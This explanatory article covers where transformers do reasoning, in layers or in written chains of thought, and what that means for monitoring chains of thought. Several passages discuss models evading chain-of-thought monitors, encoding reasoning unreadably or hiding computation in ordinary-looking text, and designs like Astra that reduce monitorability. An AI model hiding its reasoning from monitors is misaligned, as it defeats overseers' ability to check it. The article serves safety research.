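# Where reasoning computation happens in language models: inside the forward pass or in the written chain of thought

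## What happens in one forward pass, and what does writing a token add?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues, one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word. The network computes a probability for every possible next token, given the text so far. A sampling step then picks one and adds it to the end of the text, and the process repeats. Nearly all leading models use the transformer, a network design introduced in 2017.

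A language model can work on a problem in two ways. It can answer immediately, doing all the work in the numbers that pass through the network while it computes the next token. Or it can write intermediate steps and build on them, much as people do long division on paper. Researchers call this intermediate text a chain of thought (CoT). Around 2022, users obtained it with prompts such as "let's think step by step". Since then, developers have trained reasoning models to write a long chain of thought before they answer, usually through reinforcement learning that rewards a correct final result. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that this training puts little direct pressure on the text itself. Training improves the chain of thought through its contribution to the answer.

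The same paper calls for developers to use automated monitors that read the chain of thought and flag signs of intended misbehaviour. Such monitors, like users who read the steps to check an answer, can only catch reasoning that goes through the text. It therefore matters in practice how much of the reasoning does so, and working that out requires a fairly exact picture of what a transformer does between one token and the next.

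### One token's way through the network

*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) uses the example "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon?" The answer is 74 + 6 = 80. Suppose the prompt ends with "Answer:" and the model has to predict the next token. A forward pass is one run of the network from the input tokens to that prediction.

A forward pass begins by looking up each token of the prompt in a table that has one row of numbers for every token in the model's vocabulary. This row is a vector called the token's embedding. In DeepSeek-V3, an open model from late 2024, the vocabulary has 129,280 tokens and each row has 7,168 numbers (Zhang and Su, *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models*, 2025). Each token also has a position, its place in the sequence, and the network keeps a separate column of activations (intermediate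 numbers) for every position. The vector at each position then goes through a stack of layers. DeepSeek-V3 has 61 of them (DeepSeek, *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024).

Each layer reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. After any layer, the vector is therefore the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all layers up to that point. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. The stream carries information from earlier layers to later ones but does no processing of its own. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream until a later layer cancels it.

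A layer has two parts, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention moves information between positions, using many heads that work in parallel. At the position of "Answer:", a head computes a vector called a query and compares it with a key vector from that position and every earlier one. The comparisons give a set of weights that sum to one. The head uses these weights to average another set of vectors, called values, and adds a projection of that average to the residual stream. A head can therefore bring over whatever the network has computed at the word "carbon". The MLP transforms the vector at one position without reading from any other, and also adds its output to the stream.

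After the last layer, the network multiplies the final vector at "Answer:" by a matrix with one row per vocabulary token. This step, the unembedding, gives every token a score, or logit, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If the computation went well, "80" gets a high probability. The sampler draws a token from the distribution and appends it to the text. The network then looks up that token's row in the embedding table and feeds it into the first layer at a new position.

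### Information moves up and to the right

If one pictures the layers as stacked vertically and the positions as running from left to right, information has two ways to travel. Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026), in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*, write them roughly as follows, where h(i, ℓ) is the vector at position i after layer ℓ, and L is the number of layers:

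- Attention: h(i, ℓ) → h(j, ℓ+1), for any position j at or after i.
- Token feedback: h(i, L) → probabilities → sampled token → h(i+1, 0).

Attention can carry information to higher layers and later positions, but never to lower layers. Suppose a result forms at layer 40 above the word "carbon". Layers 41 and up can use it, at that position and all later ones. Layer 10 can't use it at any position, because it reads only layer 9's output. The sampled token is the only way to bring a late-layer result back to the first layer, and it can carry only what fits in the choice of one token. Korbak and colleagues conclude that any long enough series of dependent steps must pass through the chain of thought at some point. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, call the longest series that can avoid the chain of thought a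 model's opaque serial depth.

The restriction measurably lowers accuracy on questions that take two lookups, where the second depends on the result of the first. Tirosh and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Biran and colleagues in which some models finished the first lookup in such a late layer that too few layers remained for the second. When the experimenters copied the vector from the late layer back into an earlier one, the models correctly answered up to 66% of the questions they had gotten wrong.

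Tirosh and colleagues built the missing path into the network by passing the model's probabilities for the most likely tokens to the next position, along with the sampled token. They trained two-layer models to follow five objects through a series of rearrangements. After 40,000 training steps, an ordinary transformer could follow up to 6 rearrangements and did no better than chance on 12 or more. A model with the extra path, trained step by step for the same number of training steps, solved every length up to 16, the longest in its training. These are tiny models on an artificial task, and the ordinary transformer had to answer in a single pass without writing anything. But both models had two layers, and the extra path added only 7% to the parameters, so the difference most likely comes from the path.

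All this applies to the standard transformer. Some researchers have proposed a design called continuous latent chain of thought, which feeds the last hidden vector back in as the next input. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that information could then move from the last layer back to the first without passing through a readable token.

### Three places where work can happen

The simplest place for a computation is in the successive layers at one token position. For example, lower layers at "Answer:" might gather 74 and 6 from earlier positions, and higher layers might add them. Each step uses some of the model's 61 layers, so a sum will fail if it needs more steps than the remaining layers can perform.

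The network can also spread computation across many positions. It runs all its layers at every token of the prompt, so it may compute the number for tungsten at the word "tungsten", long before using it at "Answer:". Implementations store the keys and values of earlier positions in the KV cache, which gives later positions access to the results computed there. Even positions with irrelevant text can hold useful results, and Brauer and colleagues found intermediate results in the activations above rows of dots. Extra positions allow more parallel computation, but they do not lengthen the chain of dependent steps. Each hop to the right through attention also goes up a layer, so information travels at most L steps within one pass, as He, Fan and colleagues (2026) put it in *Ceiling of a Task*.

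The third place is the sampled text. If the model writes "tungsten is 74", the token for 74 becomes input to the next forward pass and goes through all 61 layers. A chain of 1,000 tokens gives 1,000 passes in sequence, and each can build on the output of the earlier ones.

The effects of the forward pass, the content of the written tokens, and the positions those tokens occupy are hard to separate in practice. Every written token comes from a full pass that reads from the cache of all earlier positions, so the text affects the answer only through the network's computation. Deleting a chain of thought removes both its content and its positions, and a fall in accuracy could come from either loss. This is why some experiments keep the positions but remove the content.

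### Does anything survive outside the text?

*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) explains that the KV cache is not a private memory alongside the written words, because for a fixed model it depends only on the tokens. If you delete the cache and run the same text through the network again, you get the same keys and values, apart from rounding. Keeping the cache only saves the time needed to recompute them. Sampling introduces chance, but the token it selects becomes part of the text.

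Levy and colleagues offer an analogy in which a person sits in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds the person's memory resets, so only what is on the board carries over. In each interval they may read the board and add one word. But they might do several sums in their head before writing down one result, or use abbreviations that nobody else would understand, so someone reading the board could easily misjudge how the work is going.

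So there is no need to look for a hidden state that persists independently of the text. We still don't know what the network computes from the text, or how close this comes to what a human reader would understand. Brauer and colleagues changed a model's answers by swapping cache entries between runs while the visible tokens stayed the same. This is consistent with Levy and colleagues' account, since the text determines the cache in any ordinary run. But a person who has only the text can't see what the network derives from it.

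### The capacity of a token and of a vector

A token from DeepSeek-V3's vocabulary of 129,280 carries at most 17 bits, since the base-2 logarithm of 129,280 is 16.98. The residual vector at one position has 7,168 numbers. At 16 bits each, that is 114,688 bits, so a chain of thought would need about 6,750 tokens to match the raw capacity of a single vector. The cache holds a compressed version, but it still keeps 512 numbers per layer at each position, or about 31,000 across all layers, plus a small part that encodes word order. The gap remains in the larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), which has 1.6 trillion parameters to DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion but also uses vectors of 7,168 numbers.

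Both channels carry less information than their raw capacity allows. A token carries the full 17 bits only if every token in the vocabulary was equally likely, and most text is far more predictable than that. A token that the model gave a 95% probability carries about 0.07 bits.

The vector's figure overstates what later layers can use by even more. Everything in the vector derives from the text so far, so for a fixed model it contains no information that the text lacked. It adds the result of computation in a form that later layers can use, but they can read only part of it. Each attention head reads the vector through a narrow projection, mostly 128 numbers wide in DeepSeek-V3, and no layer can use differences smaller than the rounding error. Neurons also share limited space in the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues estimate that halfway up a 50-layer transformer, the neurons in earlier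 layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by about a hundred to one, and all of them communicate through it.

A few bits are often enough to pass on a result. The token "80" carries no more than 17 bits, however much computation went into finding it, and every layer can use it once it is written. Because a token holds so few bits, it cannot carry the network's whole internal state forward, so a chain of thought is at best a selection from what the network computed. This limit doesn't tell us how much of the reasoning goes through that selection.

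### Instruments for looking inside

To find that out, researchers have to examine the activations as well as the text. What they often hope to find is a circuit, a set of components inside the network, with their connections, that carries out an identifiable computation. (He and colleagues, like Brown-Cohen and colleagues, use the word for the Boolean circuits of complexity theory, which are something else.)

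The simplest tool for reading an intermediate layer is the logit lens. It applies the unembedding to that layer's vector, as though the network ended there, which gives a ranking of vocabulary tokens. If "74" ranks first at a middle layer, the network has probably retrieved tungsten's atomic number by then. Researchers can also train a small classifier, called a probe, to read a given fact from activations, including facts that don't correspond to any single token. Both methods show that information is present, but not that the network uses it.

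Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in its activations. The experimenter runs the model on two inputs, replaces some activations in one run with those from the other, and checks whether the output changes. For example, replacing carbon with iron (atomic number 26) in the prompt changes the correct sum from 80 to 100. If patching activations from the iron run into the carbon run moves its answer from 80 towards 100, the answer depends on something in those activations. The cache swap by Brauer and colleagues is a version of this method.

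### Load-bearing and faithful reasoning

Two properties of written reasoning are easy to confuse. The text is load-bearing if the answer causally depends on its content, and faithful if it accurately reports what produced the answer.

An example from Levy and colleagues shows that an answer can depend on written text that doesn't explain how the answer was computed. The Catalan numbers begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, and each new one comes from multiplying earlier ones in pairs and adding up the results, so that 42 = 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1. Suppose a program writes 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 and then answers 42, reading back its own output at every step. If the 14 is changed to 15, the answer becomes 44. The answer depends on the written numbers, though they don't show the multiplications. A second program works out two numbers at a time and writes only the later one, so its record before the answer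 is 1, 5. A third adds 10 to everything it writes and subtracts 10 from everything it reads. Its record is 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, which looks like nonsense but works just as well for computing the answer. A model could also settle on an answer first and then write an accurate account of how it got there, in which case the text would be faithful but the answer wouldn't depend on it.

He and colleagues measure the first property by the load-bearing gap, which is the accuracy a model loses when an experimenter replaces its chain of thought with something else. They stress that none of their results requires the chain to be faithful or even readable. Korbak and colleagues also acknowledge that a model could use tokens with meanings of its own. They expect current models mostly to use words in their ordinary sense, because training on human text strongly biases them toward doing so. The way information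 flows through a transformer neither supports nor contradicts this empirical claim.

### The main tests

Experimenters mostly study these questions by altering the written chain of thought, and the type of alteration matters. He et al. distinguish erasing a chain, which replaces it with something unrelated to its content, from truncating or shuffling it, which leaves some of the content and perhaps a stated answer. A drop in accuracy after any of these changes is hard to interpret by itself, because the model may have needed the missing content or may have handled the damaged text badly.

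In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) describe another weakness of cutting a chain short. They stopped a model after each sentence of its reasoning and made it answer immediately, 100 times per sentence. If the decisive step always comes late, all the earlier sentences look useless by this measure, even the one that led to that step. To avoid this, they use resampling, in which they let the model continue freely from the same point many times, with and without a given sentence, and compare its final answers.

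| Test | What the experimenter changes | What the result can show |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | The model must answer at once, with no written reasoning. | What the network can do silently, using its layers and the positions of the prompt. |
| Filler | Dots or counting stand between question and answer. | Whether extra positions help when the text carries nothing about the problem. |
| Truncation | The reasoning stops early and the model answers from what is left. | How soon the written part is enough for the answer. It can undervalue early steps that lead to a decisive later one. |
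| Corruption | Errors go into the reasoning, or its parts change order. | Whether the answer depends on the content. If the answer stays the same, the model may have ignored the error or corrected it. |
| Paraphrase | The wording changes and the meaning stays. | Whether the model relies on anything in the exact words beyond their ordinary meaning. |
| Encoding | The model reasons in a cipher or another form that people cannot readily follow. | Whether text can be load-bearing and unreadable at once. Success shows an ability and leaves open whether models use it unprompted. |
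| Probing | The text stays as it is; the experimenter reads the activations. | Where and when an intermediate result is present. Showing that the answer depends on it takes activation patching as well. |

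## How long a chain of steps fits into one forward pass?

Adding 16 numbers takes 15 additions, but eight people can finish in four rounds by adding the numbers in pairs, then adding the eight results in pairs, and so on. Each round halves how many numbers are left, so with enough people, 1,024 numbers take only ten rounds. Work that can be divided this way is parallel. Extra people don't help with serial work, such as squaring a number, keeping the remainder after dividing by a large fixed number, and repeating this on the result a thousand times. Each squaring needs the previous result, and nobody knows how to skip ahead without the prime factors of the fixed number. The time that serial work takes depends on its depth, the number of steps that have to happen one after another.

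A forward pass can compute at thousands of positions in parallel, but in DeepSeek-V3 a result can go through at most 61 layers before the network has to produce a token. Complexity theorists have worked out which problems require too many sequential steps for any network of this kind, and researchers at Google DeepMind have counted the steps available in particular models.

### What a fixed number of layers can compute

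Theorists compare a transformer to a Boolean circuit, which is a set of simple operations, called gates, connected by wires. The circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to an output.

TC0, short for threshold circuits of constant depth, is the class of problems that can be solved with one circuit for each input length. All of these circuits must stay within some fixed depth, and the number of gates can grow no faster than a fixed power of the input length. The gates can be AND, OR, NOT and majority, which outputs 1 if at least half of its inputs are 1. Each gate can take any number of inputs. These circuits can add, multiply, divide and sort.

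William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023) that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't solve anything outside TC0 in a single pass. Shallow threshold circuits can perform the sums, products, comparisons and similar operations that make up each layer, and stacking a fixed number of shallow circuits produces another shallow circuit.

Following five objects through a series of rearrangements, the task that Tirosh and colleagues gave their two-layer models, probably lies outside TC0. If TC0 circuits could do this for every length, TC0 would contain all of NC1, a class of problems that most complexity theorists believe is larger, though nobody has proved it. With four objects, the task is in TC0. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of planning in a system whose states change partly by chance. Under widely believed conjectures, circuits whose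 depth grows only logarithmically with input length can't solve this problem in general.

The proof requires limited precision, because a number with unlimited digits could hold the entire input. Merrill and Sabharwal let the number of bits in each activation grow with the logarithm of the input length, just enough for an attention head to average over all positions. Real hardware uses a fixed number of bits, often 16. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Zhiyuan Li and colleagues (2024) proved that fixed precision confines a single pass to AC0, a smaller class without majority gates. AC0 circuits can't tell whether a long string contains an odd number of ones, a result that doesn't depend on any conjecture.

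### Written steps and blank tokens

Both groups also proved results for models that can write before answering. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), Merrill and Sabharwal show that what the model can solve depends on how the number of written steps grows with the input length. If the steps grow only with the logarithm of the length, the model gains very little. If they grow in proportion to the length, it can solve the five-object task for any number of rearrangements, for instance by writing down the new order after each one. If they can grow as any fixed power of the length, the model can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. These results assume a slight change to how the network normalises its vectors.

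Li and colleagues show that with T written steps, a transformer of fixed depth and fixed precision can solve any problem that a Boolean circuit with T gates can solve. In their construction, the model writes the gates' values one at a time. Each pass only has to look up the values that feed the next gate and combine them, which a shallow network can do easily. They also trained small transformers on serial tasks, including repeated squaring and sequences of rearrangements, and found that written steps raised accuracy most in the networks with the fewest layers.

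Blank tokens, by contrast, can help a transformer that is too narrow for a problem, but they add no depth. In *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025), Merrill and Sabharwal added meaningless tokens to the input, again up to a fixed power of its length. They showed that such a transformer can solve exactly the problems in TC0 (strictly, in a version of it where one simple rule describes the circuits for all lengths). Running the same layers repeatedly does add depth. If the number of repetitions grows with the logarithm of the input length, the padded transformer can solve problems in TC1, where circuit depth may grow at the same rate. Whether real models benefit from filler tokens has to be tested experimentally.

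### Why the theorems do not settle what a given model can do

All these results apply to inputs that grow without limit. A real model has a maximum context length, and an enormous lookup table, which counts as a constant-depth circuit, could solve the task for every input up to that length. The theorems rule out a single network that solves the five-object task at every length, but they don't establish where a particular network will start to fail.

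That point could be very far away. Rearrangements can be combined in pairs, like the 16 numbers at the start, so 16 of them take four rounds. If a network needs two layers per round, 61 layers are enough for 30 rounds, which could combine about a billion rearrangements, far more than fit into any current model's context. But a theorem can show that suitable weights exist without showing that training will find them, so a real model might fail at 20 rearrangements for reasons unrelated to TC0.

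### Counting the steps in a particular model

Opaque serial depth is an attempt to replace these asymptotic statements with a number for each model. Brown-Cohen and colleagues break the network down into elementary operations. Counting layers would be simpler, but they point out that it's unclear what counts as a layer. An attention layer does more than a single matrix multiplication, and normalisation steps may or may not count as layers.

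Each gate in these circuits either combines two numbers with an associative operation, such as addition, multiplication or taking the larger one, or applies a function made of smooth (analytic) pieces to a single number. Each gate adds 1 to the depth, and all numbers have the same fixed precision. Because a gate takes at most two numbers, summing n numbers requires a tree of additions with log2 n levels, rounded up.

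The depth of a network is the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function and whose size grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of parameters. The size limit excludes giant lookup tables.

For a model that writes many tokens, opaque serial depth is defined by treating the whole process as one large circuit, in which each pass feeds its token into later passes. Some points in this circuit are marked as interpretable. In an ordinary language model, these are the tokens of the prompt and the output, including the chain of thought. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path from one interpretable point to another that doesn't pass through a third.

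Their smallest example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output:

- In the first hidden layer, each neuron multiplies the input by a weight and applies an activation function. That makes 1 + 1 = 2.
- In the second, each neuron multiplies four values by weights at the same time (1), adds the four products in two rounds (2) and applies the activation function (1), which makes 4.
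- The output multiplies four values by weights (1) and adds the products (2), which makes 3.

The total is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. This is an upper bound, because a shallower circuit might compute the same function. Finding the shallowest one is intractable for networks of realistic size, so every published figure for opaque serial depth is also an upper bound.

### The figures for Gemma 3

Brown-Cohen and colleagues did the same calculation for Gemma 3, a family of open models that Google released in 2025. T is the number of tokens in the context, which is at most about 32,000 for the smallest model and 128,000 for the others.

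| Model | Layers | Upper bound for T tokens | Upper bound at the longest context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,370 + 8·log2 T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,036 + 10·log2 T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,482 + 16·log2 T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,322 + 20·log2 T | 11,662 |

Doubling the context from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens raises the bound for the 27B model from about 11,521 to 11,541. Only ten of the model's 62 layers attend to the whole context, and each of these sums over all positions twice, once to normalise the attention weights and once to average the values. Doubling the context adds one round to each of those 20 sums.

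Pasting the extra 1,000 tokens into the prompt adds only those 20 operations of depth. If the model generates the tokens instead, each one allows another full pass of about 11,500 operations, so a calculation that passes its result through the text at every step could be up to 11.5 million operations deep. The continuous latent design, which passes on vectors instead of tokens, would allow about the same total depth over 1,000 steps, but nobody could follow the calculation without a way to interpret the vectors.

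Each of these operations is much smaller than a step of reasoning. In the 1B model, a typical layer accounts for 169 of them: 71 in attention, 28 in the MLP, 2 for adding results to the residual stream, and 68 for normalising vectors.

Much of that normalisation can happen alongside other work. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) brought the same layer down to 73 operations and the bound for the whole 1B model from 4,490 to 1,954. It lets a gate compute any function of two 32-bit values, so one gate can do several simple operations at once. Both figures for the model are valid upper bounds under slightly different rules, so the absolute numbers don't mean much on their own. Ratios between models are more informative if the same people calculate both bounds in the same way.

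Even the ratios between models' bounds need careful interpretation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote a program to compute bounds automatically, and its results for Gemma 3 are about 28% higher than their calculations by hand. They also ran it on a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token uses only some of the MLPs in a layer. The bound was 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, and they concluded that the design probably reduces depth. But their model had 28 layers to Gemma's 48 and narrower vectors, and they evaluated it on 512 tokens. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) used the program on the newer Gemma 4 family, with 256,000 tokens for every model. The bound was 21,235 for the mixture-of-experts model with 26 billion parameters and 13,750 for the conventional model with 31 billion. The earlier comparison therefore doesn't support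 a general rule that mixtures of experts reduce depth.

### What counts as readable

The choice of interpretable points can matter far more than any of this. DiffusionGemma, a 2026 Google model built on the mixture-of-experts version of Gemma 4, fills a canvas with random tokens and then revises the whole canvas up to 48 times, rather than generating text from left to right. Each revision passes on the current tokens and, for every position, a vector that blends the candidate tokens' embeddings, weighted by probability.

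If nobody can read those vectors, an opaque path can run through all 48 revisions. The bound is then 608,016, or 28.6 times that of the comparable Gemma 4 model. If the vectors count as interpretable, the path ends after one revision and the bound drops to 23,571, or 1.1 times. (The model usually stops after 12 to 16 revisions, so the larger figure is a worst case.)

Engels and colleagues tested whether the smaller figure is justified. They kept only the candidates with a probability above 3% in each blend and evened out the rest. The model did as well as before on programming, mathematics and science benchmarks, so it doesn't seem to need anything else in the vectors. They then looked at the candidates they had kept in answers to 800 user prompts. Even in the first revisions, more than 85% were the final word at that position, a final word nearby, or a similar word.

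This is good evidence that people can read most of what passes between revisions, at least in this model. But the finished text doesn't always show all the work. In one example, the researchers asked for a number sequence in which each term depends on earlier ones, and told the model to replace the final digit 3 with the word "Gold". DiffusionGemma sometimes wrote the 3 first, used it to work out later terms, and then replaced it with "Gold", so the digit didn't appear in the final answer.

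Sheffield and colleagues, mostly at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, would still assign DiffusionGemma the high figure. They propose a stricter rule for what counts as an interpretable point. Pre-training must have taught the model to produce human-understandable output at that point, the output may contain only tokens whose meaning comes from pre-training, and developers must not have trained the model to use the tokens as a code for other data. They also rule out training that adjusts the tokens as if they were continuous internal values. Blended tokens fail this test because blending allows more possible outputs than the original vocabulary contains. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would instead count blends as interpretable if the model's training is otherwise unchanged.

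The rule is lenient in another respect, because tokens still count as interpretable even if reinforcement learning gradually turns the chain of thought into gibberish. Sheffield and colleagues chose this so that developers can calculate the depth from a model's design and training plan before training it. As a result, a low depth doesn't guarantee that the chain of thought will be readable.

### Slow growth, and the case of Astra

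For a standard transformer with L layers, vectors of d numbers and a context of S tokens, Sheffield and colleagues give the approximate depth as L × (4·log2 d + log2 S + 17), with each logarithm rounded up. A model with 60 layers, vectors of 8,192 numbers and a context of 131,072 tokens has a depth of about 60 × 86 = 5,160. Doubling the vector width raises the depth to 5,400, while doubling the number of layers raises it to 10,320.

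Developers have mostly made models bigger in ways that add little depth. Among open-weight models, Sheffield and colleagues found that depth grew roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters active for each token. None of the open models with a chain of thought had a depth above 17,000. If training compute keeps growing fivefold each year and depth keeps growing with parameters at the same rate, they expect depth to double every three to four years.

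DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3 have some of the highest figures, for different reasons. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 12,200 operations come from a normalisation procedure that repeatedly rescales a table of 16 numbers and has no learned parameters. Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their measure, since no dangerous reasoning could take place in that procedure. They are more concerned about Kimi-K3, which replaces some of its attention with a recurrent mechanism that does add depth.

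Developers can also add depth by running the same layers more than once before producing each token. *The Specter Of Neuralese* (2026), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, illustrates this with a four-layer network in which layers 2 and 3 run three times. The data go through layers 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3 and 4, so the network is as deep as an eight-layer network.

At the start of September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had used a looped design of this sort in its new model, Astra. Several safety researchers were alarmed (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future…*). Some worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied on X on 2 September that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability" caused by confused reporting (TNW, 2026). He said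 the depth of the computation graph in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4".

If that is right, Astra is nowhere near a model that reasons for thousands of steps without writing anything. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, an essay from the same month, infers that OpenAI probably limited the number of loops to keep the depth down. Outsiders can't check the comparison with GPT-4, though, because OpenAI has never published that model's number of layers. The comparison may also understate how much depth has increased. Sheffield and colleagues think it plausible that OpenAI's models just before Astra were no deeper than GPT-4, or somewhat shallower. Astra could then be two or three times as deep as its immediate predecessors, when a doubling would have taken years at the historical pace.

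It also isn't clear which paths Pachocki counted. In an ordinary transformer, information moves up a layer each time it passes to a later position. *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded-depth argument for CoT monitorability* (MBaert, 2026) discusses looped designs where this isn't true. If all the loops share one cache, the first loop at a new position can read what the last loop computed at an earlier one. The opaque path could then grow with every token of text, even if the number of loops per token stayed small.

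No public evidence shows that Astra works this way. With reasoning switched off, MBaert found that Astra could handle a series of arithmetic updates about four times as long as the next best OpenAI model could. MBaert adds that this result proves nothing by itself, and better training could have produced it.

Sheffield and colleagues report that, according to OpenAI's documentation, Astra's chain of thought is substantially harder to monitor than those of earlier models. They say added depth might be a cause, but this hasn't been established. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka notes that loops let a model do more computation before each token, so it may need fewer tokens, but they don't suppress written reasoning. A larger model with ordinary layers could also need fewer tokens.

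### Does necessary text have to be readable?

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use depth to argue that models must think out loud on hard tasks. If a problem is too deep for one pass, a standard transformer does have to write something to solve it. It is much harder to show that a particular problem is too deep, because that requires a proof that every circuit of reasonable size for the problem is deeper than the model's upper bound. Complexity theory has no such proofs for practical tasks. The bounds are also large. Adding a million numbers takes only 20 rounds if pairs are added in parallel, so a bound of thousands of sequential operations leaves room for a great deal of computation. Sheffield and colleagues also acknowledge that some harmful actions need little serial reasoning.

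The limit on depth means a model has to write something, but people may not be able to read it. In the construction by Li and colleagues, the written steps are the values of a circuit's gates. Someone who doesn't know the circuit would see only a string of zeros and ones, even though the answer depends on every relevant digit. Some researchers have trained models to reason in newly added tokens that have no connection to human language, and these get around the limit on depth just as well as English words do. Sheffield and colleagues count such tokens as opaque because of where they come from, a distinction the theorems don't make.

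Readable tokens may still leave out the reasoning that produced them, as when the program writes down Catalan numbers but not the multiplications that produce them. A chain of thought usually explains more, because models learned from text by people who wrote out their reasoning.

The case for readable text therefore depends on this imitation continuing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect it to continue in current reasoning models, because pre-training shapes the text more than reinforcement learning does, but they warn that much more reinforcement learning could change that. Cryptographers have shown that a transformer could in principle undetectably hide a computation in ordinary-looking text.

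The main evidence that models don't readily evade chain-of-thought monitors comes from stress tests in 2025. Researchers gave models tasks that they could only do with a chain of thought and tried to get them to evade a monitor, which the models struggled to do. But those tests predate Astra. Sheffield and colleagues cite OpenAI's documentation for Astra and judge that current frontier models have fairly strong control over what they write in their chains of thought.

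## What can models work out when they must answer at once?

To complete the phrase "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model needs to know that John Lennon performed the song and that his wife was Yoko Ono. If the model can write out its reasoning, it can write "John Lennon" first and recall his wife in a later forward pass. If its first token has to begin the answer, it must do both steps in its activations. Researchers call this a two-hop question, and Lennon is the bridge between the hops.

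Two-hop questions are a popular test of silent reasoning because an experimenter can also ask each half separately. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three open models of one to two billion parameters on 20 chains of facts. Together, the models got 119 of the 120 single questions right, but each model got between 11 and 14 of the 20 combined questions right, depending on the phrasing. A typical mistake was to give the answer to the first half, such as "Denmark" for the capital of Hamlet's country, which suggests that the model had taken the first step and stopped.

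A correct answer is harder to interpret, because many texts mention "Imagine" and Yoko Ono together, and a model could link the two without going through Lennon. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes an experiment in which performance fell by nearly a factor of three after researchers removed such shortcuts.

Putting all the facts in the prompt avoids this problem, since the model has nothing to recall. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested this with seven short sentences: three people's birth years, three statements that someone was born in the same year as one of them, and a question. Guessing would be right a third of the time. Transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, were right about 50% of the time, and most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when the prompt also had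 500 tokens of background text. Leading models are much larger and train on far more text, so these results mainly show how slowly the ability develops.

The number of layers doesn't seem to be the obstacle here. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, also found that language models tend to guess when the prompt contains distracting facts. They then trained a three-layer transformer on artificial two-hop problems. It guessed for a long time, then abruptly reached 100% accuracy. Three layers were enough, but finding the right weights took a lot of training on that specific task.

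### How an attribution graph is built

Accuracy alone can't show whether a model took the intermediate step, so some researchers trace the computation itself. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's method for doing this. The method produces an attribution graph for one prompt and one predicted token, mapping which internal features influenced each other and the output.

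The neurons in a language model make poor units for such a map, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Ameisen and colleagues therefore train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's MLPs while keeping few of its own units, called features, active at a time. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP output of that layer and all later ones. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024, the largest transcoder had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token. Researchers label a feature by reading the texts that activate it and checking which output tokens it promotes.

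Swapping the MLPs for these features gives a replacement model. It imitates the original imperfectly, so the researchers make a corrected version for each prompt. They copy the attention weights from the original model's run and add "error nodes", which supply whatever the features failed to reproduce. The corrected version gives exactly the same output as the original, but nobody can interpret the error nodes.

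With attention and normalisation fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is a simple product:

A(s → t) = a(s) × w(s → t)

Here a(s) is the activity of the source feature, and w(s → t) is the combined weight of all direct paths from it to the target. If the source feature has an activity of 4 and the weight is 0.5, the edge has a value of 2. The values of all edges into a feature add up to its total input, and the feature becomes active if this total passes a threshold.

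Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. A pruning program estimates how much each node influences the output along all paths and removes the least influential ones. This usually cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and reduces the share of the behaviour explained by about 20%. Researchers then sort the remaining features by hand into groups with similar roles, such as a "Texas" group.

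The method leaves a lot out. Haiku's transcoder had a reconstruction error of 21.7%. Ameisen and colleagues tested their largest transcoder for a smaller, 18-layer model, this time without correcting for errors. The replacement model's top prediction matched the original's on 50% of prompts. They used only prompts where the original was right but less than 80% confident, which excludes the easiest predictions. In an example graph for the same model, features supplied 80% of the input to the important nodes, but they could trace only 61% of the influence on the output back to the prompt.

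Copying the attention weights also limits the graph, which shows what information moved between positions but not why the attention heads moved it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published come from that quarter.

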